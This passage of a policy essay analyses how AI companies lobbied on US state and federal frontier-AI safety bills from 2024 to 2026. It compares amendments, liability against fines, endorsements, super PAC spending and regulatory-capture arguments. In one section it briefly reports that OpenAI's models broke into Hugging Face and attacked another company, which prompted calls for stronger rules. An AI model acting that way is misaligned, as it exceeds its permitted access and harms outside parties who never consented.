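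According to the International AI Safety Report, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in its analysis of a later AI bill, early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce. Anthropic tried to avoid this dilemma by proposing to make companies liable immediately while letting them choose their methods. Whether that works depends on how well the threat of a lawsuit deters companies from risking a catastrophe.

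### What it got in August

The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that the California Legislature passed at the end of the month.

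| Anthropic's request | Text passed in August | Did Anthropic get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing, ignored or misrepresented SSPs and imminent catastrophic risks | No fines on developers for safety violations without harm or an imminent threat, but possible court orders for any violation | Partly |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division, but an existing agency takes over some of its work | Mostly |
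| Make the quality of the SSP bear on "reasonable care" | Quality is relevant but not conclusive | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Checks remain | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements about an SSP or failure to follow it | Broad protection remains, with lighter duties for contractors | Mostly not |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | No |
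| Drop the rule requiring uniform public prices for models and computing power | No such rule | Yes |
| Remove the threat of prosecution for perjury | Ordinary statements of compliance replace sworn certificates | Yes |
| Remove a catch-all category of other "grave harms" | Category remains | No |

Some of Anthropic's smaller requests were plainly fixes for flaws in the bill. The July text required developers to assess a model before "using" it, which someone could have read as a ban on running the model to test its safety. The final text exempts training and reasonable evaluation. The July text also required developers to specify their tests before training began. Anthropic pointed out that a training run may last months, so nobody can list every test in advance. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a similar reason in *SB 1047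 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for letting developers record their tests before release instead. People who wanted a strong bill therefore agreed with Anthropic on this point.

The bill also became stricter in a few respects. The first annual audit moved from 2028 to 2026, and the state could now issue binding rules for auditors instead of guidance. Developers had to publish redacted versions of their SSPs and audit reports, instead of sending these documents only to the Division. Anthropic was not responsible for every August change, whether it loosened or tightened the bill. Calvin attributed the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, and some of those groups, like Anthropic, had wanted the Division removed.

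### The letter of 21 August

Six days after the committee's vote, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom. Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and its own version, which seems about right based on the table. It now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

Anthropic said that companies like itself could probably manage the burden of SB 1047. It particularly liked the duty to be honest about safety and security protocols, since some companies had no such plan, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading people about its test results. But it thought the new arrangements for auditors were ambiguous, and that the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred could lead to overreach. It also regretted that the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad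 whistleblower protections remained in the bill.

Several people read this as support. Campus Technology ran the headline *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. A supporter of the bill wrote in *SB 1047*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version before coming out in support. Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, was more careful and kept to Amodei's own words about benefits and costs.

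Amodei's August 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047 was a favourable assessment from an expert with a stake in the bill, which is worth something to a governor, but it wasn't an endorsement. Amodei offered to "inform your decision" by setting out pros and cons, advised Newsom on how the state should carry out the bill if it passed, and gave general advice on AI regulation that would apply whether or not it became law. He never asked Newsom to sign it. By contrast, Anthropic (2025) opened its statement on SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, by writing that it "is endorsing SB 53".

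It is slightly odd that Amodei stopped there. Newsom could only sign the bill or reject it. If it would probably do more good than harm, the obvious advice was to sign, unless there was a small chance that it would do enormous damage or a good chance that a veto would lead to something better. Amodei didn't claim either. He thought the remaining burdens were likely to be manageable, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. Uncertainty is a reason to recommend signing "on balance", as people often do with imperfect bills.

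He may have been unsure about the bill and careful to say so, and a company that overstates its confidence to please a legislator helps no one. But his caution also meant that Anthropic would not have to answer for the bill if it turned out badly.

### The dispute over enforcement before harm

In *California SB 1047*, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha (2024), founders of the non-profit Transparency Coalition, argued that the August amendments had weakened the bill's oversight of developers. They complained that the Attorney General could now sue a developer only after its model had caused harm, and compared this to holding an offshore oil company accountable for negligence only after a spill. Consumer Watchdog similarly wrote that the state could seek a court order only after an event.

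They were right that the amendments removed an important power, but wrong about how much was left. The final August text still allowed fines for an imminent threat and court orders against any violation, harmful or not. The July text allowed such orders only if a model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat, so the August text was broader on court orders.

Suppose three labs break the rules in 2026, and no harm has occurred or is imminent. The first has no SSP, the second faithfully follows a hopeless one, and the third has a good one but ignores it. The table shows what the state could do to each lab under the three versions of the bill.

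| | July text | Anthropic's proposal | August text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SSP | Fine | Enforcement allowed | Court order |
| Hopeless SSP | Fine | Nothing | Court order |
| Good SSP, not followed | Fine | Enforcement allowed | Court order |

Anthropic's proposal let the state act against the first and third labs, so critics are wrong to blame it for leaving them free from fines. The proposal was weakest on the second lab, where the August text is better, though perhaps not by much. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar is "high but reachable". A judge might not think that a badly written safety plan meets it. A lab that expects only an injunction ordering it to fix its plan also has little to lose by waiting for one.

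The critics' better argument, which doesn't depend on misreading the bill, is that liability after the fact works only if the company can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $30 billion could spend $1 billion on safety work that would cut the chance of a $600 billion catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The work would save society $6 billion in expected losses. But the lab can't lose more than the $30 billion it is worth, so the work would save it only $0.3 billion in expected damages, and a lab that cared only about money wouldn't spend $1 billion to do that.

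A fine for inadequate precautions avoids this problem, because the state can collect it while the company still exists. Fines would also matter for the kind of catastrophe some supporters of the bill feared, one so bad that no court would be left to hear the case. Anthropic's approach works much better for smaller disasters that a large company could pay for. SB 1047 covered both kinds, since its definition of critical harm started at $500 million of damage.

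Anthropic was aware that liability alone might not be enough. In the August letter, Amodei listed regulation of insurance and a system of private regulators as other ways to give companies the right incentives. Compulsory insurance could deal with part of the problem, since an insurer would charge a reckless lab higher premiums long before anything went wrong. But a lab would struggle to find an insurer willing to cover a $600 billion loss, and Anthropic did not ask for an insurance requirement in SB 1047.

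There were also arguments for the changes. Calvin wrote that limiting fines to harm or imminent risk answered worries about premature enforcement while still protecting the public. He preferred "reasonable care" to "reasonable assurance" because it is the usual standard in existing liability law, and because developers can't foresee everything a model will do. If officials don't know which precautions work, heavy fines may push companies to do whatever satisfies the officials. The bill also had to pass the Assembly, and Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make that more likely.

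Saunders and Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employees who had criticised the company for opposing the bill, took a middle position. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but they approved of how it had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably worth having. They wrote that OpenAI, by contrast, had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses". Their judgement carries some weight because neither of them wanted the bill to be weaker, although being more constructive than OpenAI was a fairly low standard in August 2024.

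### Telling an improvement from a dilution

Proposing amendments can be a good way for a lab to do its share, because legislators need help from people who know how frontier models work. Four questions help distinguish amendments that improve a bill from those that weaken it. It is better to ask them about each amendment than about the company, since a single letter can contain both good and bad ideas.

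SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, and compensating victims was at most a means to that end. Dropping the pricing rule did not affect this purpose, and letting developers test a model before they were sure it was safe helped it. Removing fines for inadequate safety and security protocols kept the purpose only as far as liability could prevent catastrophes instead, which it could not do for the very largest ones.

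Anthropic's request on whistleblowers is harder to defend. Under the July text, an employee could report a dangerous model to the state even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to limit the new protection to reports of false statements about the SSP and failures to follow it. But if companies write their own plans, the most useful thing an employee can report is often that the plan itself is inadequate. Anthropic's proposal let the state act on an imminent catastrophic risk but would have left it fewer ways to learn of one. The company worried about spurious complaints and leaks of its intellectual property. This worry had some basis, since officials could publish the complaints they received, but a rule keeping trade secrets out of the published versions would have dealt with it without narrowing what employees could report.

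Nearly every change that Anthropic requested would have saved it money or trouble, so the benefit alone proves little. A more useful test is whether someone with no stake in the bill could give the same reason for the change. At least two of Anthropic's reasons pass this test. Representative Lofgren, who had no lab to protect, also argued that safety science was too young for detailed rules, and a sponsor of the bill accepted the complaint about specifying tests before training.

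The reporting deadline is a closer case. Anthropic said that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people dealing with an incident than to help them, which is a reasonable concern. But if thieves copied a model that could help to build a weapon, fifteen days would be a long time for the state not to know. Requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within fifteen days would have met Anthropic's stated objection while keeping the benefit of speed. A company is easier to believe when it suggests such a compromise itself. Legislators later adopted Anthropic's number. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that SB 53 used a fifteen-day deadline.

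A weaker bill can do more good than a stronger one if it is more likely to become law. An amendment that removes a fifth of a bill's protection breaks even if it raises the chance of passage by a quarter, say from 40 to 50 per cent. Anthropic made this kind of argument in July, when it blamed much of the opposition to SB 1047 on provisions that had little to do with safety and predicted that removing them could broaden support.

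The evidence for that prediction is weak. Lofgren and Eshoo thanked the Assembly for the changes but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic construction. An industry coalition still called the amended bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted", according to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments looked "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. The Senate voted on both versions, and the number of senators opposed rose from one in May to nine in August.

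That increase doesn't show that the amendments lost the bill votes, because the campaign against it had grown in the meantime. The Assembly voted only on the amended version. A bill needs 41 votes there, and this one got 48 or 49, depending on the count, so the amendments were decisive if they brought over eight or nine members, but nobody knows whether they did. They didn't win over Newsom, who vetoed the bill mainly because it singled out the largest models. Anthropic had not asked to change that, and it had wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for coverage further.

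Anthropic guaranteed its support only if legislators made every change it requested, including some minor ones, so Wiener had to decide what to give up without knowing what he would get in return. He gave up the Division and most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm, and received a letter that stopped short of endorsing the bill. If Anthropic had named the three or four changes that would secure its support and listed the rest as suggestions, both he and the company could have made a better bargain.

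A lab that has helped to write a compromise should be willing to defend it. Otherwise the bill's author has weakened it for nothing, and the lab has gained from the changes without having to support a law that binds it. Anthropic's position is a little better than that, because it never received everything it had asked for and so broke no promise. It also wrote favourably about the bill a week before the Assembly voted, while OpenAI was opposing it. Wiener seems to have been content with Anthropic's part in the process. In his reply to OpenAI, as Longterm Wiki reproduces it, he named Anthropic among those who had worked with him to "refine and improve the bill".

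But Newsom did not veto the bill until 29 September, more than five weeks after Amodei's letter. By then the remaining question was whether he should sign it, and Anthropic had already worked out most of its answer. Anthropic could have sent a second letter asking him to sign. The press had quoted the first one, so a plain request might also have reassured people who thought no serious AI company could live with the bill.

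## Judging the whole record: later bills, lobbying and campaign money

A company might have an unusual reason for opposing a single bill, especially one as novel as SB 1047. Since the veto, states have considered several more bills on frontier AI, and people in the industry have spent heavily on electing the legislators who will write the next ones. A pattern across those bills and that spending is harder to explain by unusual reasons. But some of the money came from executives and investors, so we also have to decide which acts count as a company's own.

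### Six measures since 2025

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a lighter successor to SB 1047. It requires AI developers with revenue of $500 million or more to report serious incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote a similar law for his state, the RAISE Act. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly check by an outside auditor, while SB 3444, a rival Illinois bill, would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes. In July 2025, the US Senate dropped the federal moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Massachusetts legislators are considering independent evaluations of frontier models at least every 120 days.

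The table leaves a cell blank where there is no clear evidence of the company's own position.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 3444 | Federal moratorium | Massachusetts evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reportedly lobbied against it, later claimed to have supported it | Supported | Supported | Supported, then rejected the liability shield | Had asked for preemption | Opposed |
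| Anthropic | Supported | Supported | Supported | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| Google | | | | | Reportedly lobbied for it | Opposed |
| Meta | | | | | Reportedly lobbied for it | |
| Microsoft | | | | | Reportedly lobbied for it | |
| xAI | | | | | | |

Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times in June 2025. The Financial Times reported the same month that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and proposed no federal framework to replace them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since written that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes "a very strong federal standard" (quoted by thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A moratorium without a federal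 standard would not meet that condition.

xAI's row is empty, and Microsoft's and Meta's nearly are. Critics can quote OpenAI's reversals because it keeps taking positions, and a company that stays out of every fight gives them nothing to quote. But the argument's third premise asks each lab to help secure a binding rule. Apart from Musk's post in favour of SB 1047, xAI has even less to show for itself than a company that changed its mind.

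### OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025

While California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom about "harmonizing" state rules with federal and international ones. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) named no bill. He recommended that California treat a frontier developer as complying with state law if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI met both conditions, since it had just announced that it would sign the European code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models.

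OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and gave its reasons. About 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and OpenAI thought a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. It argued that start-ups would struggle with costs that large firms could absorb, and that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from the burden on their competitors. Lehane also argued that federal agencies could run tests that states could not, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise.

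The last of these reasons is sound, and so is the general idea of avoiding duplicate paperwork. The European code is roughly comparable in strength to California's rules, and if it already requires a safety plan as good as the state's, it makes sense to accept that plan. But Lehane's wording would also have let a developer choose an agreement with a federal agency instead, and he didn't say what that agreement would have to contain. It could have been far weaker than the state's rules. A developer could have satisfied California by letting CAISI test its models for national security risks, without publishing a safety plan or telling the state about an incident.

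Sources disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill, while Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Both could be true if OpenAI began supporting SB 53 only after it became law. But a lab does little to fulfil its promotional duty by supporting a law that already exists.

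### The Illinois liability shield

In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would have shielded a frontier developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, as long as the developer had published a safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This protection covered cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's spokesperson argued that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

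Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company supported SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents. Legal scholars also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law usually holds companies in highly dangerous businesses responsible whatever their state of mind, so the bill set a very low standard. The bill also had no way to enforce the safety plan, which was all the public would get in exchange for the liability shield.

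In 2024, Anthropic wanted liability to replace most enforcement before harm occurred. SB 3444 would have removed much of that liability too, so a lab covered by the bill would have faced no effective regulator before harm and, in most cases, no lawsuit afterwards.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes Caitlin Niedermeyer, who told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbour. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had said nothing about the safe harbour, and "some took it as an endorsement".

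OpenAI should have expected people to assume that it supported the safe harbour, as they did. The safe harbour was the bill's main provision, OpenAI stood to benefit from it, and OpenAI had testified for the bill without mentioning it. Still, OpenAI corrected the record within weeks, in testimony to the legislators handling the bill. It also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a much stronger bill.

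SoylentNews reports that SB 315 makes the largest AI firms publish safety plans and yearly reports on independent testing, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic had objected to the same deadline in SB 1047, so its support for SB 315 suggests it had either changed its mind or decided the deadline wasn't worth losing a bill over. Fernandez said leading firms were already doing this sort of testing voluntarily. Supporting the bill therefore required less change from them than it might seem, though a law would stop them from quietly dropping the testing later.

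### Evaluations every four months

The Massachusetts proposal is a harder test because it goes beyond what other states require. The state Senate added it to an economic development bill in July 2026. Outside organisations would assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The organisations would publish their findings, but the state couldn't use them to halt development. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* would also require a yearly compliance audit and a risk report that developers update every 180 days.

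Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarises The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois's yearly audits. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared those audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He warned that these evaluations would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks.

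This is a better objection than the one in OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, because it identifies a specific provision and harm. An amendment could address it, for instance by letting a company release a defensive tool while a review was still under way. It's less clear why the review would delay a release at all, since the state can't use it to stop development. The review would certainly take staff time, and outsiders would need secure access to an unreleased model.

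Illinois's audits are a weaker substitute, though. They mainly check whether a lab follows its own safety plan and makes the disclosures the law requires. A lab that follows a hopeless plan would probably pass an Illinois audit, but a Massachusetts evaluator would examine the model itself and might find the danger. Fowler's comparison weakens his argument, because an annual inspection is enough for a car only when engineers already know how engines fail.

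In July, Lehane (2026) had already set out OpenAI's case for uniform state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He praised California, New York and Illinois for what he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until Congress can adopt the result as a national standard. He urged other states to keep to the same core elements, and warned them against "policy creep" and against conducting highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. He didn't mention Massachusetts, but the warning closely fits that state's proposal.

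His reverse federalism gives states a useful role, which OpenAI had hardly allowed them in 2024. But if every state must copy the last one, nobody can improve on the first law, and it will be hard to keep up with a technology that changes every few months. OpenAI also tended to recommend standards it had already accepted. These were the European code and the CAISI agreement in 2025, and Illinois's law in 2026.

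The Massachusetts bill was still in a conference committee in mid-November, and NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the deadline for a compromise. OpenAI and Google therefore still have time to propose a version they could accept.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. OpenAI said its own similar safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

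OpenAI's request was much more specific than a general call for regulation. It would have added duties to an existing law with a threshold and an enforcer, and those duties would have applied to OpenAI. They also bear directly on the race, since a lab that has paid for such safeguards is at a disadvantage until its rivals have to pay for them too. But OpenAI made the request on 21 August and the legislative session ended on 31 August, which left very little time to turn it into a bill.

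On 9 September, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do, with common testing requirements, independent assessment and incident reporting for the handful of labs at the frontier. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. He said the company had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", citing the abilities of its new model, Astra, and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

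Unlike Altman's turn against prior approval in 2025, this change of position followed from the evidence OpenAI gave for it. OpenAI may not have moved without pressure, as its models had just attacked another company and voters were turning against AI. But a real accident is a good reason to change one's mind.

The four endorsements count for less than the reversal. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. Only SB 1119, on chatbots used by children and teenagers, would put substantial duties on OpenAI itself, and it has little to do with the race. All four bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Newsom signed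 SB 1119 the following day.

A late endorsement can still matter when the governor might veto a bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic never plainly asked him to sign it, so OpenAI was more forthright about these four bills than Anthropic was about SB 1047.

In the same post, Lehane counted "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts" among the things OpenAI had supported. This is accurate, since the bill contains yearly audits, but most readers would not realize that OpenAI had written to Massachusetts lawmakers a few weeks earlier to object to the bill's more demanding evaluations.

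OpenAI's record improved a good deal between August 2025 and September 2026, but unevenly. A company can't make up for resisting one demanding bill by endorsing several that require little of it, just as the factory owner couldn't make up for fighting the filter bill by supporting better training for river inspectors.

### Campaign money

Which bills pass also depends on who sits in the legislature. The largest AI group in the 2026 midterms was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network began in August 2025 and wants a single national framework for AI. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt described its aim as "embracing innovation and advancing responsible policies", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Critics think it mainly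 wants weak rules.

The network reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network's biggest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the New York Times, reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September 2026.

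In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Meta also used its own money, launching two super PACs in August and September 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. CNBC's figures, cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, are lower because they cover only independent expenditures reported by 20 October. By that count, Leading the Future had spent about $34 million and the groups that want stronger safeguards $39 million.

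The two sides fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him. He lost the June primary with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39. Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in the House. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

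Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These totals make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, since many of its candidates held safe seats. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the federal filings shortly before the election and found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that most of their money in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

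But such spending can also work by frightening people who aren't on the ballot. A state legislator who watched a well-funded group spend millions against Bores might decide to write a bill about something else. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, thinks that was the purpose. Nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write, so it's hard to know how well the tactic worked. Wiener's election probably weakened the threat, and Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to the issue.

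Lobbying reports are even harder to interpret. American companies must disclose each quarter how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. Money spent to pass the FRONTIER Act therefore looks the same as money spent to defeat it. Google and Microsoft also lobby on taxes, competition and government contracts, so a large total doesn't show that they tried harder than Anthropic to influence AI law. A record of what each company's staff asked for would be much better evidence than its spending.

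### Which acts count as the company's

Anthropic's gift to Public First Action and Meta's super PACs are plainly attributable to the companies. Brockman's donation is harder to attribute to OpenAI, because he is entitled to political opinions and the money is his own. If a company had to answer for everything its executives did with their own money, it would have a reason to police their politics, which would be worse than the original problem. The same standard would apply to Amodei, whom NDTV Profit lists among Public First's funders.

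However, Brockman is OpenAI's president, and laws on AI affect both the company and, presumably, his wealth. Politicians and reporters tend to connect Leading the Future with OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI wants them to. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill will react to the money in much the same way whether it came from Brockman or the company. It would be odd to ignore a large effect on a law's chances because he used his own money.

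Investors are further removed, and OpenAI can't fire them. Andreessen Horowitz, the two men's firm, has stakes in many companies and its own reasons for wanting light regulation, and it would probably have funded Leading the Future whatever OpenAI thought. Trade associations are different because their members pay for them. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Apple, opposed both SB 53 and SB 315. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, complained that SB 315 would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Google might disagree with that, since associations speak for many members. But a company that prefers not to attack a popular bill under its own name can let an association do it.

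A reasonable rule is that a company answers for what it funds, what it directs, and what it could publicly disown but does not.

Funding is the easiest part to apply, but its weight depends on what the money was for. Anthropic gave to a group whose purpose was to influence elections on AI, so it should answer for the group's advertisements and choice of candidates. Google's dues pay for the Chamber's work on many subjects, so they connect Google less closely to any one letter. Direction covers cases where the company pays nothing. If its chief executive asked an investor to finance a campaign against a bill, the company would still be responsible.

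The requirement to disown political acts needs limits, or a company would have to issue a statement whenever an employee put up a campaign sign. It should apply only when the company knows about the act, outsiders would reasonably take it to reflect the company's views, and it might affect a law on which the company has taken a position. Under these conditions, silence is evidence about the company's views, because a short statement would be easy to make. The company only has to say that it disagrees, and doesn't have to stop its executives from donating or punish them for it.

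Legislators can quote a specific disavowal. After Niedermeyer disowned the safe harbour in SB 3444, no Illinois senator could defend it by saying that OpenAI wanted it. A disavowal also works only for acts that the company neither funds nor directs, so Meta couldn't disown its own super PACs. Both points weigh against the objection that this makes responsibility too easy to escape, since OpenAI could issue a press release while its president kept making political donations.

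Timing matters too, as the Bores race shows. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act. If so, its president was helping to pay for a campaign against the man who wrote a law the company supported. This may be innocent, since someone can accept a state law and still prefer candidates who want a national one. But OpenAI could have said before the June primary that it didn't object to Bores's law and had no part in the effort to defeat him. In his September post, Lehane claimed credit for supporting the law and didn't mention the campaign against Bores. Brockman's decision not to give a further $25 million counts in his favour, but it came three months after Bores had lost.

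By the same rule, Google is partly responsible for the Chamber's opposition to SB 315 unless it told Illinois legislators that it disagreed. It could have said whether it supported the bill, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

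## Self-interest, and the law Anthropic drafted in 2026

David Sacks, the president's technology adviser, thinks a company's call for regulation is suspect if the rule would make the company richer, even if the company pays for, directs and openly stands behind everything it does to promote the rule. Whether he is right depends partly on how a company can profit from a rule that binds it, which economists had worked out long before anyone lobbied about AI.

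### How a rule can pay the firms it binds

George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with much at stake will organise and pay for the rules they want, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars have little reason to notice. Established firms want, among other things, to control the entry of new rivals. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not let any new trunk line start up since the board's creation in 1938.

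In 1983 Bruce Yandle explained why such rules often come with a moral argument. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers quietly help keep it in place. An AI lab can be both, since its staff may fear a catastrophe while its investors welcome the prospect of fewer competitors.

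The same year, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a large firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose a law makes every AI company spend $20 million a year on audits, and that a large lab sells 200 million subscriptions at $200 a year while a start-up sells 500,000 at the same price. The audits cost the large lab 10 cents per subscription and the start-up $40, so the start-up has to charge more or close. If the large lab can then raise its price by $1 without losing customers, it takes in an extra $200 million a year, while the audits cost it $20 million.

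A size threshold changes this, because a law that covers only companies with revenue above $500 million costs the start-up nothing. The start-up keeps its price where it was, and the giant is simply $20 million worse off. The table shows audit costs as a share of revenue. In the last row, companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion need only a simpler audit that costs $5 million.

| | Giant ($40 billion) | Mid-sized lab ($1 billion) | Start-up ($100 million) |
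|---|---|---|---|
| Same audit for everyone | 0.05% | 2% | 20% |
| Audit only above $500 million | 0.05% | 2% | 0% |
| Two levels of audit | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0% |

A single threshold protects start-ups but leaves mid-sized labs with a burden forty times heavier than that of the largest developers. Tiers narrow that gap but don't close it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has tiers like these. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model. If it has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, it must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over that period must also hire a licensed verifier.

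In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These rules would cover a lab that spends billions on research and sells nothing, but the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act would not, because they require both revenue and spending.

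### Sacks's charge

Sacks was making his accusation well before Amodei's November 2026 plan. In October 2025, responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

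Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei rejected the accusation and stressed how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei also noted that start-ups are important customers of Anthropic, so it would gain little by ruining them.

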